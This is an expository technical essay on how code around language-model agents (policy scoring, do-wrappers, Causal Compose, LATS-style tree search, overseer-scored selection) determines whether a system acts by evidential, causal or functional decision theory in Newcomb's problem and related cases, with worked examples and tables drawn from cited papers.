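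Code can avoid the problem by scoring policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It considers many possible probabilities of one-boxing and calculates the average payoff of each. The boxes in their experiment held $1 and $10, and the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%. With the payoffs of the running example, the same calculation gives a threshold of 50.05%, the same as EDT's. The researchers gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn them. In a scaffold, a programmer could ask the model what a system that usually takes one box would earn, and what a system that usually takes two would earn.

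### Imposing do(a) from outside the model

Code can also force a forecast to treat the action as an intervention. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, a paper from October 2026, tests a "do-wrapper" that works with any model that forecasts the next state of a system:

1. The model predicts the next state as if the agent did nothing.
2. Code overwrites the variables that the action sets, using the values the action would give them.
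3. The model continues the forecast from the altered state, again with no action.

The programmer only needs to know which variables each action sets. The model never receives the action as an input, so its forecast can't use the choice itself as evidence.

Madapathi used the wrapper in a planner that forecasts three steps for each of six candidate actions. The planner rejects actions it predicts will break a safety limit and picks the one with the best predicted result from the rest. If none remain, it does nothing and defers. The tests ran on seven simulated systems, each with 10 or 20 variables that influence one another.

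Three standard types of forecasting model served as baselines. The table gives their excess safety violations when each action set one variable. A planner that knows the true system scores 0, and one that assumes actions have no effect scores 1.

| Forecasting model | 10 variables, without wrapper | 10 variables, with wrapper | 20 variables, without wrapper | 20 variables, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
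| Variational autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Dreamer-style recurrent network | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Small transformer | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The wrapper helped every baseline, and it also helped when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training. Even with the wrapper, the baselines did worse than Madapathi's model, which learns a separate mechanism for each variable. That model scored 0.25 on the smaller systems and 0.41 on the larger ones.

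Intervening on the wrong variable does more harm than having no explicit intervention. A version of Madapathi's model that learned its own internal variables applied each intervention to a variable that didn't correspond to the intended one. It scored 0.68 on the smaller systems, worse than all three baselines. Adding the wrapper reduced its score to 0.34.

These results come from synthetic systems that favour Madapathi's model, and the study tested no language models. The paper withdraws its first version's claim of 36 times fewer safety violations than a transformer. The original model had learned no causal links, and the original task mostly tested whether models could handle action values outside their training range.

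The experiment doesn't compare EDT with CDT either. The actions in the training data were random, so no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome, and conditioning on an action was equivalent to intervening. The wrapper therefore had no misleading correlation to remove, and what it corrected was how the models represented actions.

In Newcomb's problem, the wrapper would make the system follow CDT, because the model forecasts the contents of the opaque box before it is given an action, and the code uses the same forecast for both actions.

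A language model's forecast depends on the order of the text in its prompt. If "the system takes one box" appears before the model forecasts the contents of the opaque box, the model can treat the sentence as evidence about the prediction. To have the model treat the action only as a cause, the code has to settle the contents first, for instance by sampling "full" or "empty", before it adds the action and asks for the payoff.

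### Causal Compose

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) study agents that work with several connected services, such as a shopping agent that coordinates payment and delivery. A world model trained only on past sequences may learn that a shipment usually follows a payment update, and then wrongly predict a shipment when the agent itself changes the payment.

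Song and Cai prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this error if a hidden factor influences both the action and the result. They measure a forecast's average squared error when the agent intervenes. Even the best forecaster trained only on observational data has an extra error equal to the average squared gap between its forecast and E[result | do(a)].

In the stock-trading example, the uninformed system gains or loses $100 with equal probability when it buys. A forecast of $0 is off by $100 each time, so its average squared error is 10,000. The forecast of $100 learned from the expert is exact half the time and off by $200 otherwise, so its average squared error is 20,000. The extra 10,000 is the square of the $100 gap between the two forecasts. Errors of this kind can grow or cancel out when code chains forecasts over many steps.

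Their remedy, Causal Compose, learns which services affect which others. Code records what the agent does in one service and what changes in another, and keeps the links that recur with a consistent direction and delay. When the language model proposes an action, the code checks its prerequisites and forecasts its effects. If a prerequisite is missing or the forecast conflicts with the intended effect, the code sends the action back for revision. After each action, the code compares the forecast with the result.

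This procedure treats the agent's past actions as interventions, which is sound only if no hidden factor influenced those actions. The theorem about learning the links bounds the chance of missing a real link but not the chance of keeping a false one.

Song and Cai tested the method on ALFWorld's household tasks and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed:

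| Forecasting method | ALFWorld | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| World model from past sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| World model with the true causal links | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Causal Compose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Causal Compose did best on all three, and on two of them the world model trained on past sequences did worse than having no world model. But the improvement can't come from knowing the causal links alone, because the agent that received the true links did worse than Causal Compose each time. How the prompt presents the information also matters. In a separate τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true links from 45% to 75%, without changing the links. The agent results in the table have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai describe such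 results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

The simulated systems provide clearer evidence for the theorem. As the hidden factor's influence rose from zero to its highest setting, the observational model's squared error increased from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal links stayed near 0.04.

The theorem counts a forecast as correct when it equals E[result | do(a)]. This standard suits the stock trader, but in Newcomb's problem it assumes the causal side of the dispute. If the opaque box has an even chance of being full, the interventional forecast for one-boxing is $500,000. A forecast of $900,000 then counts as $400,000 too high, even though one-boxers who face this predictor average $900,000.

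## Tree search over several steps

The selection rules so far compare single actions. When a task takes several steps, code can explore whole sequences of actions before it commits to the first one. It stores them as a tree in which the root is the current situation, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that follows. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, which adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm known from programs that play Go, to agents built on language models.

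### How Language Agent Tree Search works

LATS repeats six operations until it solves the task or runs out of budget:

1. Selection: starting at the root, code follows the branch with the highest UCB score (defined below) until it reaches a node with no branches.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several actions from that node, usually five. The environment carries out each one and returns what happened.
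3. Evaluation: the model scores each new node. Code combines this score with a second one that is higher for actions the model proposed repeatedly.
4. Simulation: the agent continues to the end of the task. The model proposes and scores actions, code follows the highest score, and the environment returns a final reward r.
5. Backpropagation: code passes r up the tree and updates every node on the path.
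6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and code adds this to later prompts.

The weights therefore supply the actions, most of the scoring and the reflections, while hand-written code decides where to search next and how results add up. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") score of a node s is

V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s)).

V(s) is the node's value, N(s) is the number of runs that have passed through it, and N(p) is the number that have passed through its parent p. The programmer sets w, the exploration weight. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. After each run, code sets

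V(s) = (V_old(s) × (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s),

where N(s) already includes the new run. This makes V(s) the average result of all runs through s.

Suppose an agent can repair a program by patching one function (A) or rewriting the file (B). The result of a run is the share of tests that pass at the end, and w is 1. For simplicity, the search ignores the model's own scores and tries each action once before using the formula.

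| Run | UCB score of A | UCB score of B | First action | Result | Average for A (runs) | Average for B (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0.6 | 0.60 (1) | – |
| 2 | – | – | B | 0.4 | 0.60 (1) | 0.40 (1) |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.23 | A | 0.3 | 0.45 (2) | 0.40 (1) |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.45 | B | 0.8 | 0.45 (2) | 0.60 (2) |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.43 | B | 0.6 | 0.45 (2) | 0.60 (3) |

Before run 4, A scores 0.45 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.19 and B scores 0.40 + √(ln 3 / 1) = 1.45. With w = 0, the code would have run A again and missed B's better result. In a deeper tree, the code uses the same formula to choose among the actions that can follow A or B.

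After five runs, B has both the most visits and the highest average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes LATS as choosing the most-visited action at the root when the search ends. The search code in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for testing agents on video games, uses the same rule. The original LATS instead stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, and on programming tasks it submits the solution with the highest value.

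Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of LATS mattered on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly with LATS. Replacing the hand-written UCB search with a depth-first search that drops low-scoring branches reduced this to 42%, and removing the model's score reduced it to 37%. In this test, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, which most agents don't get in real use.

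Later systems have changed the selection step too. *TreeSeeker* (2026), a method for long web searches, replaces the numerical formula with a textual scoring rule based on a branch's value, remaining uncertainty and risk.

### Averaging, maximising and the final pick

A tree search can pass values up the tree by averaging them or by taking the maximum, among other ways. Suppose action A leads to two branches worth 100 and 0, and action B leads to two worth 60 each. If the search visits every branch equally often, averaging gives A 50 and B 60, so the code picks B. Taking the maximum gives A 100 and B 60, so the code picks A.

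If the branches are the agent's later options, the maximum is correct, because the agent can take the branch worth 100 when it gets there. If the branch is random with equal odds, the average is correct. Calculating expected utility over several steps therefore requires taking the maximum wherever the agent chooses and the probability-weighted average wherever the outcome is random. *PlanU* separates these cases in its tree by placing the available actions below each state and the possible resulting states below each action.

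LATS averages at every node, including those where the agent chooses. With enough runs this does little harm, because the UCB formula assigns a growing share of them to the best later option. In the example, A's average passes B's once more than 60% of the runs through A go to the branch worth 100. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which used this kind of search in a general-purpose learning agent, relies on the same convergence. With few runs, however, averaging undervalues an action that has one excellent continuation and many bad ones.

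Taking the maximum over chance events causes a different error, because it values an action by its best possible outcome. EDT, CDT and FDT all weight outcomes by probability, so a search that takes this maximum follows none of them.

The rule for the final pick can also matter. Suppose 40 runs through A average 0.60 and four runs through B average 0.55. The last run in the budget goes through B and returns 1, which raises B's average to 0.64. The highest-valued rule now picks B, while the most-visited rule picks A. Counting visits gives some protection against top scores inflated by a few lucky runs. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) uses the highest-valued rule for agents that browse the web. Its search stops when a page's score passes a threshold or the budget runs out, and the agent then goes to the best-scoring state it has found.

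### Newcomb's problem in the tree

A search can try actions in the real environment, try them in a copy that code can reset, or have a model predict their results. LATS acts in the real environment and needs a way to undo each step. That is easy when the state is just text, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some environments don't allow it. The search in the Arcade Learning Environment runs a game emulator, which is a resettable copy. RAP, an earlier method that Zhou and colleagues compare with LATS, has the language model predict the result of each action.

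In Newcomb's problem, a search that acts in the real environment has already made its choice in the first run. If code can instead put the money back and reset the boxes to exactly the same contents, the first run reveals what the opaque box will hold in every later run, and taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes when the chooser knows the contents.

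If the search takes place in a model's imagination, the model has to supply the contents, and the result depends on when the code asks for them. One program asks before the search begins:

```
1  contents = model("Is the opaque box full or empty?", situation)
2  for each run:
3      a = the action with the highest UCB score
4      r = payoff(a, contents)
5      update the average and visit count of a
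6  choice = the action with the highest average
```

All branches share one answer, so two-boxing averages $1,000 more than one-boxing whether that answer is "full" or "empty". The system therefore takes both boxes, as CDT recommends.

The other program asks after it has picked an action, and includes that action in the prompt:

```
1  for each run:
2      a = the action with the highest UCB score
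3      contents = model("Is the opaque box full or empty?", situation, a)
4      r = payoff(a, contents)
5      update the average and visit count of a
6  choice = the action with the highest average
```

If the model treats the action as evidence, it outputs "full" in 90% of the one-boxing runs and 10% of the two-boxing runs. The average payoffs approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the system takes one box. The search code is otherwise identical, so someone who checked only the UCB formula and the final pick could not tell the two systems apart.

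Two details can hide the causal result. First, the code might prompt the model for new box contents before each run, still without mentioning the action. Random differences in the contents then outweigh the $1,000 difference between the actions, much as noisy scores did in best-of-n selection. If the box is full half the time, two-boxing gets the higher average only about 53% of the time with 100 runs per action, and reaching 98% would take about two million runs per action. Using the same draw for every branch removes this noise.

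Second, the most-visited rule may fail to separate the actions even when they share a draw. If code rescales the payoffs so that $1,000,000 counts as 1, the actions' averages differ by only 0.001. With w = 1, the exploration bonus outweighs that difference, and each action has exactly 50 visits after 100 runs. The highest-valued rule picks two-boxing at once.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, explain why the position of the chance event matters. As with single actions, EDT lets the action change the belief about a hidden state, such as the contents of the box, and CDT does not. If a modeller removes the hidden state and describes the contents as a random event after the action, with the same overall probabilities, EDT's recommendations stay the same. CDT's become identical to EDT's, because there is no longer a hidden state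 whose probability the intervention leaves unchanged. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainties belong in the hidden state. In the two programs above, the programmer decides by choosing where to put the line that requests the contents.

### One action or a whole plan as evidence

Over several steps, EDT splits into two theories, which Everitt and colleagues call action-evidential and policy-evidential. The first treats only the next action as evidence, while the second treats the agent's whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

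CDT does not split in this way. Setting a later action from outside provides no information about anything earlier, so the forecast of the next observation is the same whether the agent intervenes on one action or on the whole plan. All three theories treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state. A search that draws the hidden state once at the root and keeps it for every later step leaves out this evidence.

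A version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser may first look into the opaque box shows the difference. Assume that the box is equally likely to be full or empty and that looking is not itself evidence of either. With the payoffs and 90% accuracy of the running example, the formulas in Everitt and colleagues give these values:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
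| Look, then take one box regardless | $500,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both regardless | $501,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $900,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $101,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |

The policy-evidential agent values "look, then take one box" at $900,000, because having this plan is evidence that the box is full. The action-evidential agent considers only the act of looking, which is not evidence that the box is full. After looking, either agent would take both boxes, and Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still follow at each later step. Both agents therefore take one box without looking.

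In another of their examples, the two theories choose differently. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Seeing a doctor cures the infection but lowers utility by 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor and is healthy, it always meets a kitten. If it is infected, it meets a kitten 20% of the time and otherwise falls ill at once, and either way the untreated infection lowers utility by 10. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy agents 20%. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1, but both evidential agents would refuse because petting is evidence of infection.

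The action-evidential agent puts its chance of falling ill at once at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, its chance of being infected is only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −4.3,

which is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence of health from the start. This lowers its chance of falling ill at once to 10/31, or about 32%, and makes skipping the doctor worth −3.5. It stays home.

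This reversal depends on a detail of the model. An agent that falls ill immediately still takes a second, meaningless action, which matches "don't pet" half the time. If that action always counted as not petting, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1 to the policy-evidential agent, and both agents would see the doctor. The distinction between the theories doesn't depend on this detail, as the values for looking into the box show.

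In a tree search, the prompt at each node usually contains the actions on the path to that node but not the ones planned for later. If the model treats the actions in the prompt as evidence, the search is action-evidential. To make the search policy-evidential, the code would have to put the whole plan in the prompt before the model makes its first forecast.

With several steps, a causal search can also find ways to influence the predictor. In a third example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing makes one-boxing the better choice, and the predictor then fills the box. The causal agent signs because signing yields $700,000, more than the $501,000 it expects from refusing and taking both boxes. An evidential agent refuses because it expects $900,000 from one-boxing without the contract.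 The tree can represent this only if it places the prediction below the decision to sign and above the choice of boxes.

### Two search systems from 2026

*KARL*, the Databricks system for searching document collections, uses a much simpler method called value-guided search. At each step, the model writes two candidates for what to do next. A separate model with four billion parameters estimates the chance that each will lead to a correct answer, and code picks the one with the higher estimate. The code never returns to the rejected candidate or passes a value up the tree, so this is best-of-n with n = 2, repeated at every step. The researchers run the whole search several times in parallel and combine the answers by best-of-n or a weighted vote. They report that the benefit of value-guided search depends more on the task than the benefit of having the model combine several complete attempts.

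LATS uses one model to both propose and evaluate steps, while KARL trains its evaluator separately on the agent's own attempts, labelled by whether they succeeded. The evaluator therefore estimates the probability of success given the text so far, including the proposed step. This estimate has the form E[U | a], but the training data come from the agent, not from an expert who knew more than the agent.

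*Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) controls a robot arm by searching over predicted future states, with no language model choosing the actions. A learned policy proposes eight actions, and a world model makes eight predictions of the next state for each. The main settings repeat this to a depth of four. A full tree would have about 17 million endpoints, so code keeps only the most promising path at each level. A function trained only on real experience estimates the future reward of each action. Code combines these estimates along the path, giving each step about a tenth of the weight of the one before.

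On simulated tasks such as placing a can and fitting a nut onto a peg, the robot learned faster with the search than with the same learning algorithm alone. Two other methods that also use a learned model succeeded on only one of the four tasks, lifting an object. Looking two steps ahead generally worked best. Dong and colleagues suggest that a shallower search misses consequences and a deeper one accumulates the world model's errors.

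Their code takes the maximum over the eight predicted states as well as over the actions. This should make no difference in the tests with numerical state descriptions, because the world model there returns the same prediction each time. If the predictions varied, the code would favor an action that got one good prediction by chance. Suppose a model treats the action as evidence in Newcomb's problem and makes eight predictions for each choice. In 57% of runs, at least one of the eight predictions for two-boxing shows a full box. Two-boxing then scores $1,001,000 against at most $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so the system takes both boxes in more than half of its runs, even though its forecasts are the ones EDT uses.

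## Which decision theory governs when the parts differ

A scorer and the procedure that uses its scores can follow different decision theories. Oesterheld worked out which theory governs when an agent maximises a score, R, that an overseer (a person or a program) bases on E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)]. The agent compares actions by E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)].

### An agent and its overseer

Oesterheld's causal diagram separates the part of the world in the action's past, which influences the action, from the part in the action's future. In Newcomb's problem, the past includes whatever the predictor studied, and the future includes the payoff. The score can depend on the action, what the overseer observes of the world, and any extra information the overseer has about how to calculate the score.

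Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer counts the money before it gives the score. In the other, the money goes somewhere the overseer can't see, so it learns only which boxes the agent took. The agent knows which version it faces. The last two columns show which theory describes the resulting choices:

| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the outcome | Overseer sees only the action |
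|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |

The agent's theory governs if the overseer sees the outcome, and the overseer's theory governs if it sees only the action. The calculation for an EDT agent with a CDT overseer shows why. Let o be what the overseer observes and e its extra information. Once the overseer has counted the money, the action tells it nothing more about utility, so do(a) and a give the same estimate:

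E[R | a] = Σ P(e, o | a) × E[U | e, do(a), o]
= Σ P(e, o | a) × E[U | e, a, o]
= E[U | a].

The last step uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of one's possible future estimates equals one's present estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the score is the payoff. The agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

If the overseer sees only the action, o drops out:

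E[R | a] = Σ P(e | a) × E[U | e, do(a)]
= Σ P(e) × E[U | e, do(a)]
= E[U | do(a)].

The second line follows because the action carries no information about e. If the overseer thinks the opaque box has an even chance of being full, it gives one-boxing a score of 500,000 and two-boxing a score of 501,000. The agent reasons evidentially but still takes both boxes, because that action gets the higher score.

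When the theories are swapped, the agent uses CDT and the overseer uses EDT. If the overseer sees only the action, the agent takes one box. The agent can't change the contents of the box, but its action causes the score, and one-boxing scores 900,000.

A causal theorist who acts as overseer can't both score actions by accurate estimates of their payoff and get the agent to make the choice she considers rational. She agrees that an agent who has just taken both boxes has probably won only $1,000, so $101,000 is the accurate estimate of its payoff. But if she scores actions by such estimates, the agent will take one box. To get it to take both, as she thinks it should, she has to score two-boxing at $501,000, which is $400,000 more than she expects the agent to have won. So an engineer shouldn't read a causal scorer's numbers as forecasts of income in such cases.

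### Scores for actions that nobody has tried

In the eight-line loop, the scorer corresponds to the overseer and the selector to the agent. The scorer rates each candidate before the code carries anything out, so it has no outcome to observe and its score depends on the action alone. Code that chooses the untried action a model scores highest therefore inherits the scorer's decision theory.

Suppose a model endorses one-boxing whenever a user brings up Newcomb's problem in conversation. A programmer puts the same model into the loop, gives the selector a fixed list of the two actions, and writes this scoring prompt: "The contents of the boxes can no longer change. Estimate the payoff that this action would bring about." The model returns the causal scores, 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two, so the code takes both boxes.

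The model's opinion in conversation has no effect here because the program never prompts the model for it. To make this system take one box, a developer would have to change the scoring prompt or the selector. Training the model to argue better for one-boxing might also change its scores, but this isn't guaranteed.

Code that keeps a running average of the real payoffs from each action, and chooses by those averages, resembles an overseer who sees the outcome. Which decision theory governs then depends on how the code learns from the payoffs. The same distinction applies when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. A reward program that reads only the model's reply resembles an overseer who sees only the action, while a reward based on measured results resembles one who sees the outcome. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes how current learning algorithms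 maximise reward.

### Where the overseer result stops

Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy, and he leaves sequences of separate decisions open. It also covers only the two pure cases. Real overseers may draw on both the action and the outcome, and a small amount of one can then be enough to settle the choice. Suppose an EDT agent has a CDT overseer who counts the money in a random share s of cases and otherwise scores the action alone. One-boxing has the higher expected score if

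s × $799,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

or s > 1/800. The agent takes one box even if the overseer checks only one outcome in 500. With a CDT agent and an EDT overseer, the agent takes one box unless the overseer checks more than 799 outcomes in 800. The evidential figures prevail over almost the whole range in both cases, because they differ by $799,000 and the causal figures differ by only $1,000.

The proof also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Scaffolds often break this assumption because different calls receive different prompts. Suppose a tool has shown the proposing model that the opaque box is full, but the code doesn't copy this into the scoring prompt. An evidential scorer still returns 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, so the system takes one box. EDT would recommend taking both boxes given everything the system has observed.

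Finally, Oesterheld's agent forms expectations about its score, unlike a line of code that takes a maximum. This difference doesn't matter for untried actions, since CDT by definition recommends the action with the highest E[U | do(a)]. It matters if the selector is itself a language model that expects a reviewer to grade the result later. Such a selector has to predict its grade, and it can treat its own action as evidence about the grade or only as a cause of it.

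### What each theory varies and what it holds fixed

The overseer result covers EDT and CDT, while mechanised causal graphs can also describe FDT and several other theories. An ordinary causal diagram links events, such as a forecast, a choice and a payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second layer, in which each event has a mechanism that determines how it depends on earlier events. A decision's mechanism is the decision rule, which specifies what the agent would do in each situation.

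*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines each decision theory by the part of a mechanised causal graph it varies. In the paper's graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences both the decision and the predictor's method of forecasting, which produces the forecast. The payoff depends on the decision and the forecast.

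- EDT conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the forecast, so the probability of a full box changes with the decision.
- CDT sets the decision from outside. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the rule and the forecast keep the probabilities they had.
- FDT sets the decision rule. The decision and the forecast both lie downstream of the rule, so both change.

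The theories also treat observations differently. EDT and CDT take everything the chooser has seen as given. FDT evaluates the rule as if the chooser had not yet seen anything, a property known as updatelessness. The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 if it forecasts that the chooser will take one box on seeing the money. A chooser who sees the money and follows EDT or CDT takes both boxes. One who follows FDT takes one, because having that rule leads the predictor to put the money there.

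MacDermott and colleagues combine the three ways of varying the graph with the two ways of treating observations. This gives six theories, which they compare on three problems. In the third, the chooser plays a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with identical source code:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
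| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that uses observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Five of the six theories recommend one box in the original problem, so a system that takes one box could be following any of those five. Two pairs of theories also agree on all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT and FDT recommend different actions only in problems that some philosophers regard as poorly defined.

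A scaffold's code shows which part of the graph the calculation varies. A loop that prompts the model to score each action varies the decision, while a loop that prompts it to estimate what a system with each possible rule would earn varies the rule, as in the policy-scoring agent of Aryal and colleagues. Whether the second loop follows updateless CDT or FDT depends on what the model's estimate assumes would change. If it assumes that only this copy of the program changes, an identical opponent stays as it was and the loop defects. If it assumes a change to the source code that every copy shares, the opponent changes too and the loop cooperates.

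Someone who has to write the rule may also want to know how well each theory performs. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes judging a theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a population, for instance through education. A company does something similar when it ships the same selector to every customer. If the predictor stays 90% accurate whatever the company ships, a one-boxing selector earns far more on average than a two-boxing one. Causal theorists can accept this, just as they accept that one-boxers end up richer.

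### Why choices don't reveal the theory

A decision theory recommends an action only in combination with beliefs and values, so different combinations can produce the same choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas, whether the theories recommend the same action depends on the chooser's causal diagram, which can be wrong. A CDT agent that thinks its choice reaches back in time and fills the box will calculate $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so it will take one box, as an EDT agent would.

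An EDT agent can also act like a CDT agent, as in Neal's example of the philosophy student. If the agent already knows its own inclination before it chooses, and the predictor responded only to that inclination, its final choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box, so the agent takes both. Jeffrey and Eells tried to reconcile EDT with causal recommendations in roughly this way. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines a later attempt by Huttegger and concludes that it needs further, questionable assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with a simpler case, in which an EDT agent is certain it will take both boxes and so can't evaluate taking only one.

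Values can trade off against beliefs in the same way. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from a patient's record. If the model assigns the illness a probability of 20%, the diagnosis minimises expected loss only if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns a probability of 60%, the same diagnosis minimises expected loss even if missing an illness is somewhat less bad than a false alarm.

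In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for their beliefs and decisions separately. They tested four models, including GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, one prompt asked for the probability of the condition, and another asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the relative weights on missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals that best explained each model's choices.

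These estimated costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched 61% to 82% of a model's decisions. The models' own general descriptions of their costs matched only 24% to 58%. The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the models' decisions, but the gap still suggests that a model's account of its priorities is a poor guide to what it will choose.

Changing a model's beliefs without changing its values was also difficult. When the prompt included the true probability of illness, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become less desirable. The researchers could accurately predict the effect of adding the probability only if they let their estimates of the models' values change too. Telling a model how accurate Newcomb's predictor is may likewise change more than its belief about the predictor.

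The study can't identify a decision theory, because the theories recommend the same choices in ordinary diagnoses. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs are known, but a choice could reflect either the chooser's decision theory or its beliefs about what the choice causes. To tell which, one would have to find out separately whether the model thinks its choice influences the box's contents.

Some evidence suggests that asking models to state their beliefs is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They tested whether a single number for each case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to held-out prompts. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers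 correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. However, the questions concerned ordinary facts, and a model's beliefs about whether its own choice influences a prediction may be less stable.

Looking inside the weights doesn't automatically resolve the ambiguity either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs, its preferences and the mechanism that turns these into actions. It points out that researchers can often decode information from a model's internal activity without showing that the model's behaviour depends on it. If they decoded a belief that the box is probably full, they would still need to show experimentally that altering the belief changes the choice.

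### Four ways to attribute a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formula for EDT can be read as a constraint on the chooser's probabilities, as advice, or as a procedure to carry out step by step. "The system follows CDT" is ambiguous in a similar way. It could describe the calculation that the system performs, the views of the model inside it, or a pattern in its choices. For the system that scores causally but endorses one-boxing in conversation, these come apart:

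| What determines the theory | Verdict on this system |
|---|---|
| The process that produces the act | CDT |
| The weights, with code as their instrument | A theory that recommends one box |
| Whatever best predicts behaviour | CDT, or another theory that predicts its choices equally well |
| All the parts, if they cohere | None |

**The process that produces the act.** On this view, the scoring prompt, the model's replies and the selector together carry out the causal calculation, so the system follows CDT. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) similarly attribute beliefs and desires to the language agent as a whole, in which a program stores observations and goals as text and determines how the model uses them to plan. They compare the model to the cerebral cortex. They don't discuss decision theories, but the same reasoning would count a selector as part of the agent.

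It is hard to say where such a process begins and ends. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides an agent's behaviour between the model and the scaffold and treats tools as part of the environment. If a programmer turned the scoring call into a tool, the causal calculation would fall outside the agent under that definition, even though every choice would stay the same.

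The boundary can also include the people who built the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat alone isn't an agent under this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater cooled the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have designed it differently. By this test, a line of code that always takes both boxes has no decision theory of its own, though its programmer may have had one.

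A defender can reply that every useful attribution has to specify a boundary, and that its purpose usually determines where the boundary goes. If the purpose is to predict which boxes the system will open, the boundary has to include everything that turns the situation into an act. It therefore includes the scorer, whether or not the programmer calls it a tool, but excludes the programmer, who has no further part in the decision.

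Someone could instead say that the governing decision theory belongs to the weights, with the code as their instrument. On this view, the model is a one-boxer and the scaffold merely uses it for arithmetic. The model's causal scores don't contradict this, since a philosopher who favours one-boxing can still calculate E[U | do(a)] correctly when a student asks for it. The weights also stay the same when a developer moves the model to another scaffold, so a theory that belonged to them would apply more widely than one that belonged to a particular program.

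The same weights can behave very differently under different prompts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the bearer of mental states partly for this reason. A model's answers might favor one-boxing for one user and two-boxing for another who opens with the dominance argument, and it's unclear which answer would express the theory of the weights. "Instrument" is also an odd word for code that makes the final choice, because the model cannot reject the selector's choice the way a person can ignore her calculator.

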